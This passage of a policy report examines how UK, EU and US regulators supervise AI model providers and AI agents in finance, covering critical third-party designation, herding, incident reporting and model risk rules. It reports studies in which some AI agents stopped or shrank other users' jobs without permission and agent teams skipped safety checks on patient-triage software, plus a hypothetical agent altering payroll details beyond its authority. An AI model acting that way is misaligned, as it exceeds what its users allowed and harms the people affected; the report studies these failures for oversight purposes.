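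The last column describes what each company is known for, because the July press release does not list the services that the Treasury considers material. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the regime covers any AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of designated companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell access to AI models through their clouds, so the Treasury could have counted model access as a material service, but it has given no public sign of doing so. It described the four to MPs as the largest cloud providers to UK finance, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

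The Treasury has therefore met the cloud half of the committee's request before the deadline. It has not publicly met the AI half.

### Supervision of suppliers in the EU and US

The EU acted earlier and named more companies. In November 2025, its three financial supervisory authorities published a list of 19 critical technology providers under DORA. The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that the authorities will examine whether the companies have adequate risk management and governance.

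The 19 are Accenture, AWS, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, Microsoft, NTT Data, Oracle, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. Several of them sell AI products, but none is mainly a model developer. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year.

One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations, and it can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate with its inquiries. A provider may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using a provider.

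DORA's criteria for choosing which providers to supervise include how a large-scale failure would affect the "stability, continuity or quality" of financial services, and how easily firms could replace the provider. Because the criteria include "quality", the EU authorities have a little more room than the UK Treasury to consider wrong outputs, but they still have to start from a failure to provide the service. The EU authorities can also use DORA's contract registers, while UK regulators will not receive equivalent ones until after March 2027.

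When a US bank has another company perform certain services for it, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the bank's federal regulator examine and regulate that work as if the bank were doing it, without first designating the supplier. These services include bookkeeping, statistical work and similar functions, and could plausibly extend to repairing payments. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

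The US power suits AI agents in one respect, because examiners can look at how well a supplier does the work even if its service has never stopped and could not threaten the financial system. But the Act applies to banks' suppliers, so it does not cover a model that only insurers or fund managers use. It also does not require examiners to look at every supplier, so a model provider with thousands of bank customers could go unexamined if examiners prioritized others.

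### A model that stays available but gives wrong answers

The UK test depends on "failure" or "disruption". If a provider releases a faulty update and its model starts picking the wrong payees, the provider could argue that it is still supplying the service. The Treasury could reply that a service that gives wrong answers has failed. The second reading seems more sensible, and the Treasury has some freedom to adopt it because the law refers to the Treasury's own opinion of the threat. But the Treasury's guidance does not discuss wrong outputs.

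The ambiguity often won't matter, because the Treasury can designate a model provider solely on the grounds that an outage there could threaten the financial system. The rules on managing risks and changes would then apply to the provider's model updates, even those that don't interrupt the service.

However, a provider could escape designation if banks could cope with its outages but not with its wrong answers. Payment repair is a small-scale example. If the model is unavailable, staff can repair urgent payments by hand and leave the rest until later, but if the model makes a wrong repair, the money goes to the wrong recipient.

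The harm would still have to be very large to justify designation. If all 30 banks received the faulty update and each took nine hours to stop its agent, they would misdirect 3,240 payments worth about £6.5 million. That would badly hurt some customers but would not threaten the financial system. The test also covers confidence in the system, which might suffer if people learned that 30 banks had sent customers' money to the wrong people on the same day. The case for designation would be much stronger if the same model also checked payments for fraud and decided on loans.

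Reporting has a similar gap. Under the UK rules, a designated supplier must report incidents that seriously disrupt a systemic service or seriously harm the integrity of firms' data or other assets it can access. An attack that corrupted customer records on the supplier's servers would clearly count, but a model that read correct records and chose the wrong payee might not, because the bank's own software would make the faulty change. The supplier might also not know about the mistakes until its customers complained.

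Regulators are better placed than any single bank to notice this kind of fault. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the AI Consortium's June meeting, one workshop contrasted outages, whose effects can spread within minutes, with correlated errors, which may spread slowly and become apparent only when someone compares firms. A bank that finds 12 wrong payments an hour will probably look for a fault in its own systems, but a regulator that received the same report from 30 banks would look at the model.

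### Models sold through other companies

Many banks get their models through a cloud company. If the fictional bank used another developer's model through AWS, regulators would directly supervise AWS but not the developer. The scope of that supervision would depend on the Treasury's letter to AWS. If the letter listed only computing and storage, regulators could examine the servers that run the model but would have no clear reason to examine the model service.

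If the letter did include access to models, AWS would have to map its dependence on the developer and manage the risk. AWS could keep the model online, keep old versions available and warn customers about updates, as far as its agreement with the developer allowed. It could not correct a fault inside the model. The regulators would therefore have to influence the developer through AWS's contract, as banks do now through their own, although a cloud company has far more bargaining power than a bank.

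A developer that sells mainly through clouds and software vendors may have few contracts with banks. The Treasury must consider the number and type of firms "to which the person provides services", but its guidance does not specify whether this includes firms that receive a model indirectly. If the Treasury counted only direct customers, it could overlook a developer whose model ran inside the products of 20 vendors. It must also consider how important the services are to essential activities carried out "by any person", which gives it a reason to look beyond direct customers.

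Regulators have lacked the data to do this well, but the registers that UK firms will submit under the new rules should help. If 200 firms name 20 different vendors that all depend on one developer, regulators should be able to see this in the registers. The registers will be less useful if firms do not know which model a product uses, or if each firm considers its own arrangement too minor to report.

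### Open-weight models

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers receives no service from the developer, so the Treasury would struggle to apply a test based on disruption to services.

Banks that run the same open-weight model could still share a weakness. If a criminal found wording that reliably hijacked the model, all of them would be exposed, and no supplier would be obliged to warn them or provide a fix. The authorities put responsibility for this risk on firms. In May 2026 they told firms to manage cyber risks from frontier AI throughout their supply chains, including in open-source software, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026).

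Direct supervision could help if most banks rented an open-weight model from one hosting company, because the Treasury could designate the host. Regulators would have to work through the banks to oversee copies that banks run themselves. Regulators could ask banks to record the name and version of each open-weight model they use, so that somebody could tell every user about a newly discovered flaw.

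### Whether to designate AI developers now

The Bank of England accepts that the regime could cover AI developers. In the April letter to the Treasury Committee, Breeden wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI service provider if the failure or disruption of its services would pose risks to financial stability. This leaves open whether any provider already meets that condition.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. The FPC found in April that firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the financial system. Only about 7% of the AI systems firms reported in the 2026 survey were of high materiality. The regulators will have much better evidence from the registers in 2027, and a different developer may dominate the market by then. They have also just begun to supervise nine large companies, and the Treasury wants to keep the number small.

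Supporters of acting now can point to how long the regime has taken. Just over three years passed between the 2023 Act and the first designations taking effect. Even with the rules in place, each new designation takes about six months, and the supplier then needs time to map and test its services. Firms' use of AI could grow considerably in that time. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

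The market also shows signs of concentration. An AI Consortium workshop found few alternatives to the main suppliers of models and computing power, although it relied partly on a survey of members' professional contacts. HSF Kramer reports that the Mills Review expects much of the critical infrastructure in financial services to run on AI by 2030. The FPC said in July that advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability, making it more important to put the regime into operation.

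The technology companies may not resist designation much. Financial Institutions News reports that the biggest providers, in their replies to the Treasury Committee, expected to become critical third parties. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, has meanwhile softened the demand for AI designations by the end of 2026, saying after the July announcement that ministers might one day have to consider bringing individual AI companies into the regime.

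The evidence so far supports preparing to designate a developer more than designating one immediately. Few firms let agents carry out sensitive tasks, and nobody has published figures showing that one developer's failure would threaten the UK financial system. But the regulators could decide now what would justify designation, such as a certain number of large banks relying on one model for payments or fraud checks. They could begin the six-month process when the registers showed that a developer had reached that level.

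The regulators also have a quicker option for models that banks reach through the four designated cloud companies. They can review which of these companies' services count as material, so they could seek to add model access without waiting for a new designation. The cloud companies would then have to map which developers they depend on, test what happens if a model becomes unavailable and manage the risks of model updates. A developer that sells directly to banks would remain outside the regime until the Treasury designated it.

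## Many agents acting at once, inside and outside regulated firms

Supervising a model's developer helps when the model is faulty, but does less when a model that works well leads thousands of agents to do the same thing on the same day. Every firm could stay within its own impact tolerances while the agents' combined actions drained a bank of deposits or pushed down the price of government bonds. Some of these agents will belong to customers, and no bank will have chosen or tested them.

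### How sensible actions add up to harm

Suppose the fictional bank holds £20 billion of savings, and customers let AI assistants manage £6 billion of it. The assistants move a customer's savings whenever another bank pays at least 0.25 percentage points more. If a rival raises its rate one morning to 0.3 points above the bank's, all £6 billion could be gone by the evening. Human savers might take months to move that much, giving the bank time to raise its own rate or borrow to replace the money.

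Nothing has malfunctioned. Each customer earns more interest, and the bank's payment service has stayed within its 24-hour tolerance. But a payment service that works well also lets the money leave faster. If the bank blocked the payments to protect itself, it would cause the kind of disruption that the resilience rules exist to limit.

The size of the outflow depends on how alike the agents are. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 points, the same gap would move only a quarter of the money, or £1.5 billion.

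Agents that run on the same model may act alike even if their instructions differ, a pattern economists call herding. If twenty fund managers' agents run on one model, a surprising inflation figure might lead all of them to sell the same bonds.

One agent's sales can also trigger sales by others. Suppose ten funds each have an agent that sells £100 million of a bond if its price falls 2% in a day, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.3 points. A 2% fall prompts all ten to sell, which takes the fall to 5% and may trigger agents set to sell only after larger falls. Each fund's rule would look prudent to a supervisor who reviewed it alone. Conventional trading programs can start the same spiral, but their code fixes the price that triggers a sale, whereas nobody may know an AI agent's trigger price until it sells.

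Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the effect of AI agents on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how they are spread across firms. The important variables are how much the agents differ, how tightly their decisions are tied to execution, how much infrastructure they share and how much supervisors can see. The framework is theoretical, and Gong says the paper's small empirical study does not validate it.

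### The FPC's view in November 2026

The FPC discussed agents in payments and markets on 19 November and judged that their use in systemically important functions still appeared limited (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). That fits the October survey, in which few firms used agents for the most sensitive tasks.

The committee was more concerned that agents could in future speed up movements of deposits and investments, even when acting as intended, if they respond in the same way to information or incentives. This could add to volatility and to pressure on banks' cash, and leave firms and authorities less time to react. The committee wants firms to test whether their agents stay within their objectives instead of assuming they do. It also said that the adequacy of system-level safeguards "would need to be assessed" as agents become faster and more autonomous.

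It did not recommend a new rule for agents. It also did not publish a figure for "limited" adoption, so outsiders cannot tell how much more adoption would change its judgement. Adoption inside firms is also only part of the risk, because customers' agents could withdraw a bank's deposits even if the bank used no agents itself.

### Evidence on herding

The Bank of England is looking for evidence through Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. The researchers will build a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are agents based on large language models. They will compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less correlated,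 according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). They also plan to study how stress amplifies the effects and whether interventions can change the agents' behaviour, according to the project's poster.

BIS launched the project in June 2026, and it was still under way in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Until BIS publishes results, the project is a reason to take herding seriously but not evidence that AI portfolio managers herd. It also covers only investment decisions, so it will reveal little about deposits or payments.

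*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market with a working order book, in which language models trade with different strategies, information and starting wealth. The models consistently followed their strategies, so firms that want varied behaviour can get some of it by giving their agents different instructions. But an agent instructed to sell into a falling market will probably do so, however bad the result for everyone else.

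A more abstract experiment shows why variety matters. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose service A or B, or waited. The group completed all eight possible jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. If all nine saw the same evidence and chose A, they would leave two jobs undone. Groups wasted capacity this way with all five models tested.

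The researchers then gave each agent a number to use when choosing a service. In two of the models, groups did markedly better when their members received different numbers than when they all received the same one, although agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way. A supervisor who tracked only the average, such as the share of agents that sell on a typical day, would have missed the difference. The experiment had no prices, however. In a real market, each sale lowers the price for the next seller, which discourages some crowding.

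The result points to a cheap remedy for the savings example. The assistants' provider could make each agent wait a random time, up to a week, before moving money. The £6 billion would leave at about £860 million a day, and a customer with £10,000 would lose at most 58p in interest. But if the bank were failing, customers with more savings than deposit insurance covers would be right to object to the delay. A provider that added delays might also lose business to one that did not.

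### Agents that pass every check

A firm's own agents can also produce a bad result together. As an example, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, imagine two equally creditworthy groups of loan applicants. People in one group have thin files, meaning short credit histories, so the lender is less certain about them. Each agent calculates a cautious score and approves anyone who reaches a fixed cut-off:

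cautious score = estimated score − caution × uncertainty

Suppose estimated credit scores average 600, with a standard deviation of 50, both for applicants with full credit files and for those with thin ones. The cut-off is also 600. If the agents cautiously deduct 10 points for a full file and 40 for a thin one, they approve about 42% of applicants with full files and 21% of those with thin files. They would still pass a check that applicants with the same score after the deduction get the same decision, because they apply the same cut-off to everyone.

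The three researchers, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, also ran simulations, which they present as illustrations of a mechanism and not as evidence about real lenders. Their example proves less than the paper's title suggests, because it would work with a single agent, and a bank that compared approval rates between the two groups would see the gap at once. It is still a good argument for checking outcomes as well as procedures. Some other failures the paper lists do require several agents, such as valid permissions that combine into an unauthorised chain of actions.

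Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a team. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. The researchers typically ran each setup about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

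With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a bank cannot infer how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent or from the same team's record on a different task.

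Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the recommender results much less clearly. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system.

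The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the behaviours. Still, a bank could easily run into the same problem. Suppose it split payment repair among three agents, with one finding the payee, another editing the instruction and a third sending the money. Each could complete its own step while none checked that the money reached the right person. The bank could make one agent or employee responsible for that check, with the power to hold a payment.

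### Agents that work for different people

Nobody can appoint a safety lead for agents that belong to competing firms or to strangers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something closer to that situation, using 77 scenarios in which several users shared a limited resource. It compared one agent serving everyone with a team of separate agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best achievable outcome or, for the clinic, as the percentage of patients handled successfully.

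| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% |

In the fourth setting, which covered group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured a user's specific request about twice as often as the teams. The problems differed between settings. In larger teams sharing a computing budget, many agents never acted. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5 never did.

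In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the important request, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 46% succeeded with nothing changed, and 73% succeeded when the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

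This is the most useful finding for banks, because a platform can impose such a check without controlling anyone's agent. For example, a bank could refuse to send a payment until the customer's agent has acknowledged a fraud warning. Finance could not adopt the single agent that did so well, because one agent trading for every fund would end competition between them. None of the scenarios involved a financial market, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much damage competing trading agents would do.

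### Tools for the whole system

In March 2024, the FPC published a macroprudential approach to operational resilience, aimed at the stability of the whole system. Breeden cited it in the June speech to support a system-wide approach, arguing that stronger defences at each firm are essential but not enough. The FPC already takes this approach in its end-of-day limit for critical payments.

The Bank of England is working with firms to identify the minimum activities in payments and core markets that must continue or restart after severe disruption. It has started with retail and wholesale payments and sterling interest rate markets, including the settlement of gilts (UK government bonds). It also plans a Systemic Resilience Council, in which senior industry figures and Bank officials would coordinate action. These measures would help if agents caused an outage, but they would not address the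 £6 billion of savings that left the fictional bank, because those payments were made properly and on time.

System-wide exercises are a better match. Besides the sector's cyber stress tests, the Bank has run market simulations with several rounds, in which firms learn what others have done and then decide again. These simulations can reveal a spiral of selling because each round depends on the last. Firms could contribute copies of their agents, and the Bank could rerun the exercise hundreds of times with slightly different news. The copies would need the live agents' instructions and limits, which firms may regard as trade secrets. A model update could also make the results obsolete.

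Breeden suggested that simulation work could also explore guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker suits a fast-moving problem with an unknown cause because it pauses trading when a price moves too far, whether or not agents are responsible. But gilts trade mostly through dealers, so there is no single exchange to halt. For deposits, the equivalent would be to stop withdrawals, which could spread the panic to other banks.

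Breeden also suggested that agents' objective functions, the goals they work towards, might incorporate public policy objectives. For instance, a fund's agent could sell more slowly when the market is already under stress. But this restraint costs money, because if nine funds hold back and the tenth sells, the tenth gets the best price and the other nine must explain the loss to their clients. The goal would therefore have to bind every large fund, including foreign ones.

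*Worse Together* offers limited support for this idea. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priorities did about as well without a leader as with one. A shared goal can evidently replace a central controller when somebody has the authority to set that goal, but investors who disagree about what a bond is worth have no shared list of priorities to follow.

### Whether the system could have a tolerance for agents

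The FPC already uses one limit that applies to lenders in aggregate. It recommended that no more than 15% of new mortgages be for 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. An individual lender may exceed 15% as long as lenders together stay within the limit. The PRA and the FCA published their final policy on this in October 2026.

The mortgage limit works because lenders know each borrower's income, one lender is responsible for each loan, and the total builds up over months. A limit for agents would be harder to design. The table gives three versions with invented numbers.

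| What it limits | Example | What supervisors would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | No large bank loses more than 10% of household deposits in a day | Daily deposit data | The harm has already begun when they see it |
| Exposure | No more than 40% of retail payments depend on agents that run on one model | A record of which model each firm uses for what | Different models can still react alike |
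| Behaviour | Agents' actions stay close to an expected pattern | Live logs in a common format | Nobody knows what level is safe |

For the third version, regulators could borrow a measure that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose for use within one institution:

M₂ = 1 − D ÷ log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the agents' actual mix of actions differs from the expected mix. M₂ is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If regulators expect 5% of savings agents to move money on a given day and 40% do, M₂ falls only to 0.86, which an official could easily mistake for a good score on the day of a bank run. Regulators would have to learn from simulations which values are dangerous, and would need to know where the money went as well as how many agents moved it.

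The exposure limit looks the most enforceable. The FPC could recommend it, and the PRA and the FCA could apply it to firms, as they do with limits on mortgage lending. But suppose banks that handle 30% of retail payments use one model, and a bank that handles another 20% adopts it. Half of retail payments now depend on that model, although no bank has done anything wrong on its own. If that exceeds the limit, the regulators would have to tell at least one bank to use a different model, which might make more mistakes. They could reduce that risk by asking banks to declare their plans before anyone has to switch.

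An outcome limit would be useful as an alarm because, like a firm's own impact tolerance, it would apply whatever the cause of the harm, including agents that regulators do not know about. Breaching it could trigger emergency lending by the Bank of England, for example. But no bank could guarantee to stay within the limit, because its customers decide when to leave. None of these versions gives the FPC control over an assistant on a customer's phone.

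### Agents that customers bring

In June, Breeden said that consumers had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. Technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate that last step. The Bank of England reports that by November, companies in other countries had launched consumer agents, and some banks had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

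The banks have practical reasons for this. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank cannot tell which of them made a payment. Agents can also create far more traffic. A million customers who each check their balance twice a day make two million requests, while agents checking every five minutes for them would make 288 million a day. Existing resilience rules cover any resulting outage, and the bank could prevent it by limiting how often each agent may connect.

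But a bank also profits when customers leave their savings at a low rate, so it has a commercial reason to keep out agents that would move the money. UK law already requires banks to give licensed companies access to a customer's payment accounts if the customer consents, and allows them to refuse only on grounds such as suspected fraud. An agent whose provider holds a licence could get access this way.

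The FPC wants to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. A bank could do this by letting the customer set limits in its app and then issuing the agent a separate credential. The bank's software would check every payment against those limits. This would also help with herding, because banks could count the transfers that agents start and supervisors could see a surge building across several banks.

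### Proving consent and paying for mistakes

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what the parties to an agent's payment need to know: who authorised it, what mandate limited it, which seller the agent chose, whether the seller delivered, and how to reconstruct all this later. These facts are harder to establish when an agent hires other agents. A travel agent might pay a second agent to find a hotel and a third to book it, when the customer approved only the travel agent. Gong suggests that registries of agents and programmable wallets, including some on blockchains, could supply the evidence, but does not consider blockchain necessary for every payment.

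Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to the series of payments it belongs to. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment. If the customer disputes a payment, the bank cannot always prove it was authorised by showing that someone used the right password. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a holiday in York for up to £800, and the agent pays by bank transfer.

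| What the agent does | Whether the customer consented | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pays £1,500 for a hotel in York | Not to this amount | The bank, if it knew or should have known the limit |
| Pays £780 for a hotel in the wrong city | To the payment, but not to the choice | The customer, unless the hotel or the agent's provider gives a refund |
| Pays £780 to a fake hotel | To the payment, but not to the fraud | Unclear |

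The first case is much harder if the customer told only the agent about the £800 limit. The bank could argue that it followed a valid instruction and that the customer should not have shared a password. UK rules make banks reimburse many people whom criminals trick into sending money, but regulators wrote those rules for human victims. It is uncertain how they apply in the third case if the criminal deceives only the agent.

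In all three cases, the agent's provider may be in the best position to prevent the mistake, but its terms may exclude liability. If banks always had to pay, they would have good reason to block outside agents, and providers would have less reason to improve their agents. If customers always had to pay, few would let an agent spend much. As a compromise, the bank could refund the customer quickly and then recover the money from whichever company broke the mandate. It could recover the money only if the records showed which company was responsible.

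Common standards would make those records easier to use. Breeden warned of fragmentation and "walled gardens" if AI firms and payment systems each develop their own protocols for agents. One company's payment system might then be unable to read a mandate that a customer gives through another company's assistant. The Bank is leading work with industry on the UK's next retail payment infrastructure and wants it to support payments by agents. But Breeden expects the biggest issues to be matters for regulation and industry standards.

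The Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents, but had not started by the end of June 2026. In November the FPC said that accountability, liability and redress "needed to be addressed rapidly", but did not mention the consultation when discussing agents. Until new rules settle these questions, banks and providers will have to address them in their own terms and conditions, and customers may not find out who pays for an agent's mistake until one happens.

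## Agent failures that existing rules miss

Besides being operationally resilient, a UK bank must report serious incidents, control the risks of the models it relies on, treat retail customers well, and make a named senior manager answerable for each part of the business. Some of these duties cover agent failures that a limit on outage hours would miss.

An agent failure can still get past all the existing rules. There may be no rule that applies, the failure may be too small or of the wrong kind to trigger the rule that does, or a firm may break a rule without anyone noticing. Regulators need to know which of these has happened, because a new rule will not help a firm that cannot detect its own mistakes.

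### Which incidents firms have to report

UK firms will report operational incidents under new rules from 18 March 2027, set out in the PRA's policy statement PS7/26 and supervisory statement SS1/26 and in the FCA's PS26/2. Until now firms have used different thresholds, categories and timelines, which made it hard for the FCA to compare events, according to A-Team Insight's *PS26/2*.

Both regulators define an operational incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts the firm's operations and either disrupts a service to an outside user or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that user's data. The PRA's *SS1/26* (2026) includes an example that resembles the fictional bank's faulty update. An analyst uploads the wrong payment configuration file, an end-of-day check fails to flag the mismatches, and the firm sends incorrect settlement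 instructions that direct money to the wrong recipients. The PRA counts all of this as one incident. A bank would therefore struggle to argue that a model picking the wrong payees falls outside the definition.

The definition also covers services that are not on the firm's list of important business services. Seven respondents asked the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to limit reporting to that list. The PRA refused, explaining that an incident elsewhere could still threaten its objectives. An agent that wrongly rejected thousands of complaints could therefore cause a reportable incident even if the bank had left complaint handling off its list and never mapped the agent.

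Impact tolerances handle a low but constant error rate badly, and the reporting rules on linked events also help with this problem. Under those rules, a firm adds up events that share a root cause, so the 432 payments the agent would misdirect in a month at a 0.2% error rate could count as one incident.

An incident is reportable only if it also reaches a threshold. The table compares the UK thresholds with the EU's under DORA.

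| | PRA | FCA | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 18 March 2027 | 18 March 2027 | 17 January 2025 |
| Threshold | A risk to the firm's safety and soundness, to financial stability (for the largest firms) or to policyholders (for insurers) | A risk of intolerable harm to consumers, to the soundness of the firm or other market participants, or to market stability, integrity or confidence | An effect on critical services, plus either malicious access that could cause data losses or at least two other criteria |
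| Deadline for the first report | 24 hours after the firm decides the incident meets the threshold | The same, but four hours after detection for payment service providers | Four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after it becomes aware of it |

Most of DORA's other criteria have fixed thresholds, such as an effect on more than 10% of a service's clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and costs and losses above €100,000. Harm to the integrity of data can also count. Smaller incidents that recur within six months and seem to have the same root cause can together count as a major incident.

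The faulty update misdirected 108 payments worth £216,000. That sum is too small to threaten the bank, so the incident probably does not meet the PRA's threshold. It probably does meet the FCA's, because the bank estimates that one misdirected payment in 50 does lasting damage, which implies that about two customers suffered harm they cannot easily recover from. In *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), the FCA also tells firms to report an incident before they breach an impact tolerance. A bank with a cap of 50 misdirected payments would know when to report, but a bank whose only limit was 24 hours without the service might decide that it had nothing to report.

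The FCA's examples for payment companies could encourage that decision. In one, an incident affects more than 10% of transactions and over 5,000 users for more than two hours. A manager who compared 108 customers with 5,000 might conclude that the incident was far too small. Under DORA, a firm counts its costs before subtracting any money it recovers. If the bank refunded all £216,000, or about €250,000, it would be well over the limit on losses, and the wrong payee details would probably meet the data criterion too. That would make the failure a major incident in the EU, though its classification in the UK would still be a matter of judgement.

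Several respondents asked the PRA for fixed thresholds like DORA's. It declined because the same incident can affect firms very differently. That is a fair reason, since a large bank can lose €100,000 in an incident that nobody outside it needs to hear about. But without fixed thresholds firms have to rely on their own judgement, which works best where they have experience, and few have any with agents.

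Even with a clear threshold, the regulators might not hear about the faulty update until 12 hours after the first wrong payment, when the fictional bank had already stopped the agent. The bank takes eight hours to detect the update, and a payment service provider then has four hours to report it.

### Near misses

Suppose the payment-repair agent changes the bank details on a payroll instruction, and an employee notices and restores them before payday. The agent has far exceeded its authority, but nobody has lost any money. Both regulators exclude near misses from the new reporting process, including incidents that a firm contains before they reach a threshold.

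The FCA reminds firms that they may still have a general duty to tell it, through their usual supervisory contact, anything of which it would reasonably expect notice. A bank might well think that one corrected payroll instruction doesn't qualify. If 40 banks each had a similar near miss and made the same judgement, the regulators wouldn't learn that agents were exceeding their authority until an agent caused a loss.

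Regulators had good reason to exclude blocked attacks, because firms block them constantly and a report on each would make the serious ones hard to find. But when an agent exceeds its authority, it shows that a permission is too wide, which is more informative than a failed attack by an outsider. A yearly count would take much less work than individual reports. For example, each firm could state in its self-assessment how many times software or staff had blocked or reversed an agent's action, and which permissions it had changed as a result.

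Regulators may also struggle to find agent failures among the incidents that firms do report. Technology and cyber problems accounted for 98% of the operational incidents reported to the FCA last year, its chief executive said in a June speech (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). The FCA's standard form has firms classify each incident as a disruption or a data loss. An agent's wrong decision has to go under one of these headings, so a regulator would have to rely on firms' written descriptions to count such decisions.

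### Model risk rules in the UK

The PRA's statement on model risk management, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024. The PRA expects banks to list their models and rank them by risk, put senior people in charge, develop and use models carefully, have independent staff validate them, and restrict or correct models that perform badly. The statement's definition of a model includes methods whose output is not a number, so it can cover a language model that picks a payee.

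SS1/23 covers only banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to use their own models to calculate capital. A small bank without that permission could give an agent the same job and access as a large bank's agent, but the small bank would not have to follow any of these principles. Neither would an insurer. Both firms still have general duties to manage risk, but those duties do not require anyone independent to test the agent.

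The principles also fit some parts of an agent better than others. A validator can test whether the model picks the right payee. But the harm the agent can do depends on its credentials, tools and instructions, and another department may control those. If the bank validated the model without checking the account the agent uses, it would miss the agent's access to payroll.

Another difficulty is how often banks review their models. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that established model risk practice assumes a stable model that a bank validates once and then reviews periodically, while generative and agentic systems need continuous oversight. The paper mainly criticises the older US guidance and how traditional banks apply it. The UK principles allow a bank to monitor an agent every hour, but a bank that reviews its models once a year could also believe it was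 complying.

### The US exclusion

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. The agencies give only the reason that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

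The payment-repair agent might have fallen outside the guidance without the footnote. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score is such an estimate, but the choice of a payee is not.

The exclusion also changes less than it seems to, because the guidance is not enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. They could therefore act against a US bank that ran a reckless agent, but the bank would have no agreed description of a careful one. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion has made it harder for US supervisors to compare agents across banks and spot the outliers.

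Industry opinion was divided. One article in the trade publication *American Banker* complained that the agencies had left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves (*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). Another argued that the technology was moving too fast for a fixed framework and that banks' existing duties still applied (*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*). State attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

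The agencies planned to follow the guidance with a public request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, said the request would come "in the near future". It was still a plan on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June examiners were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

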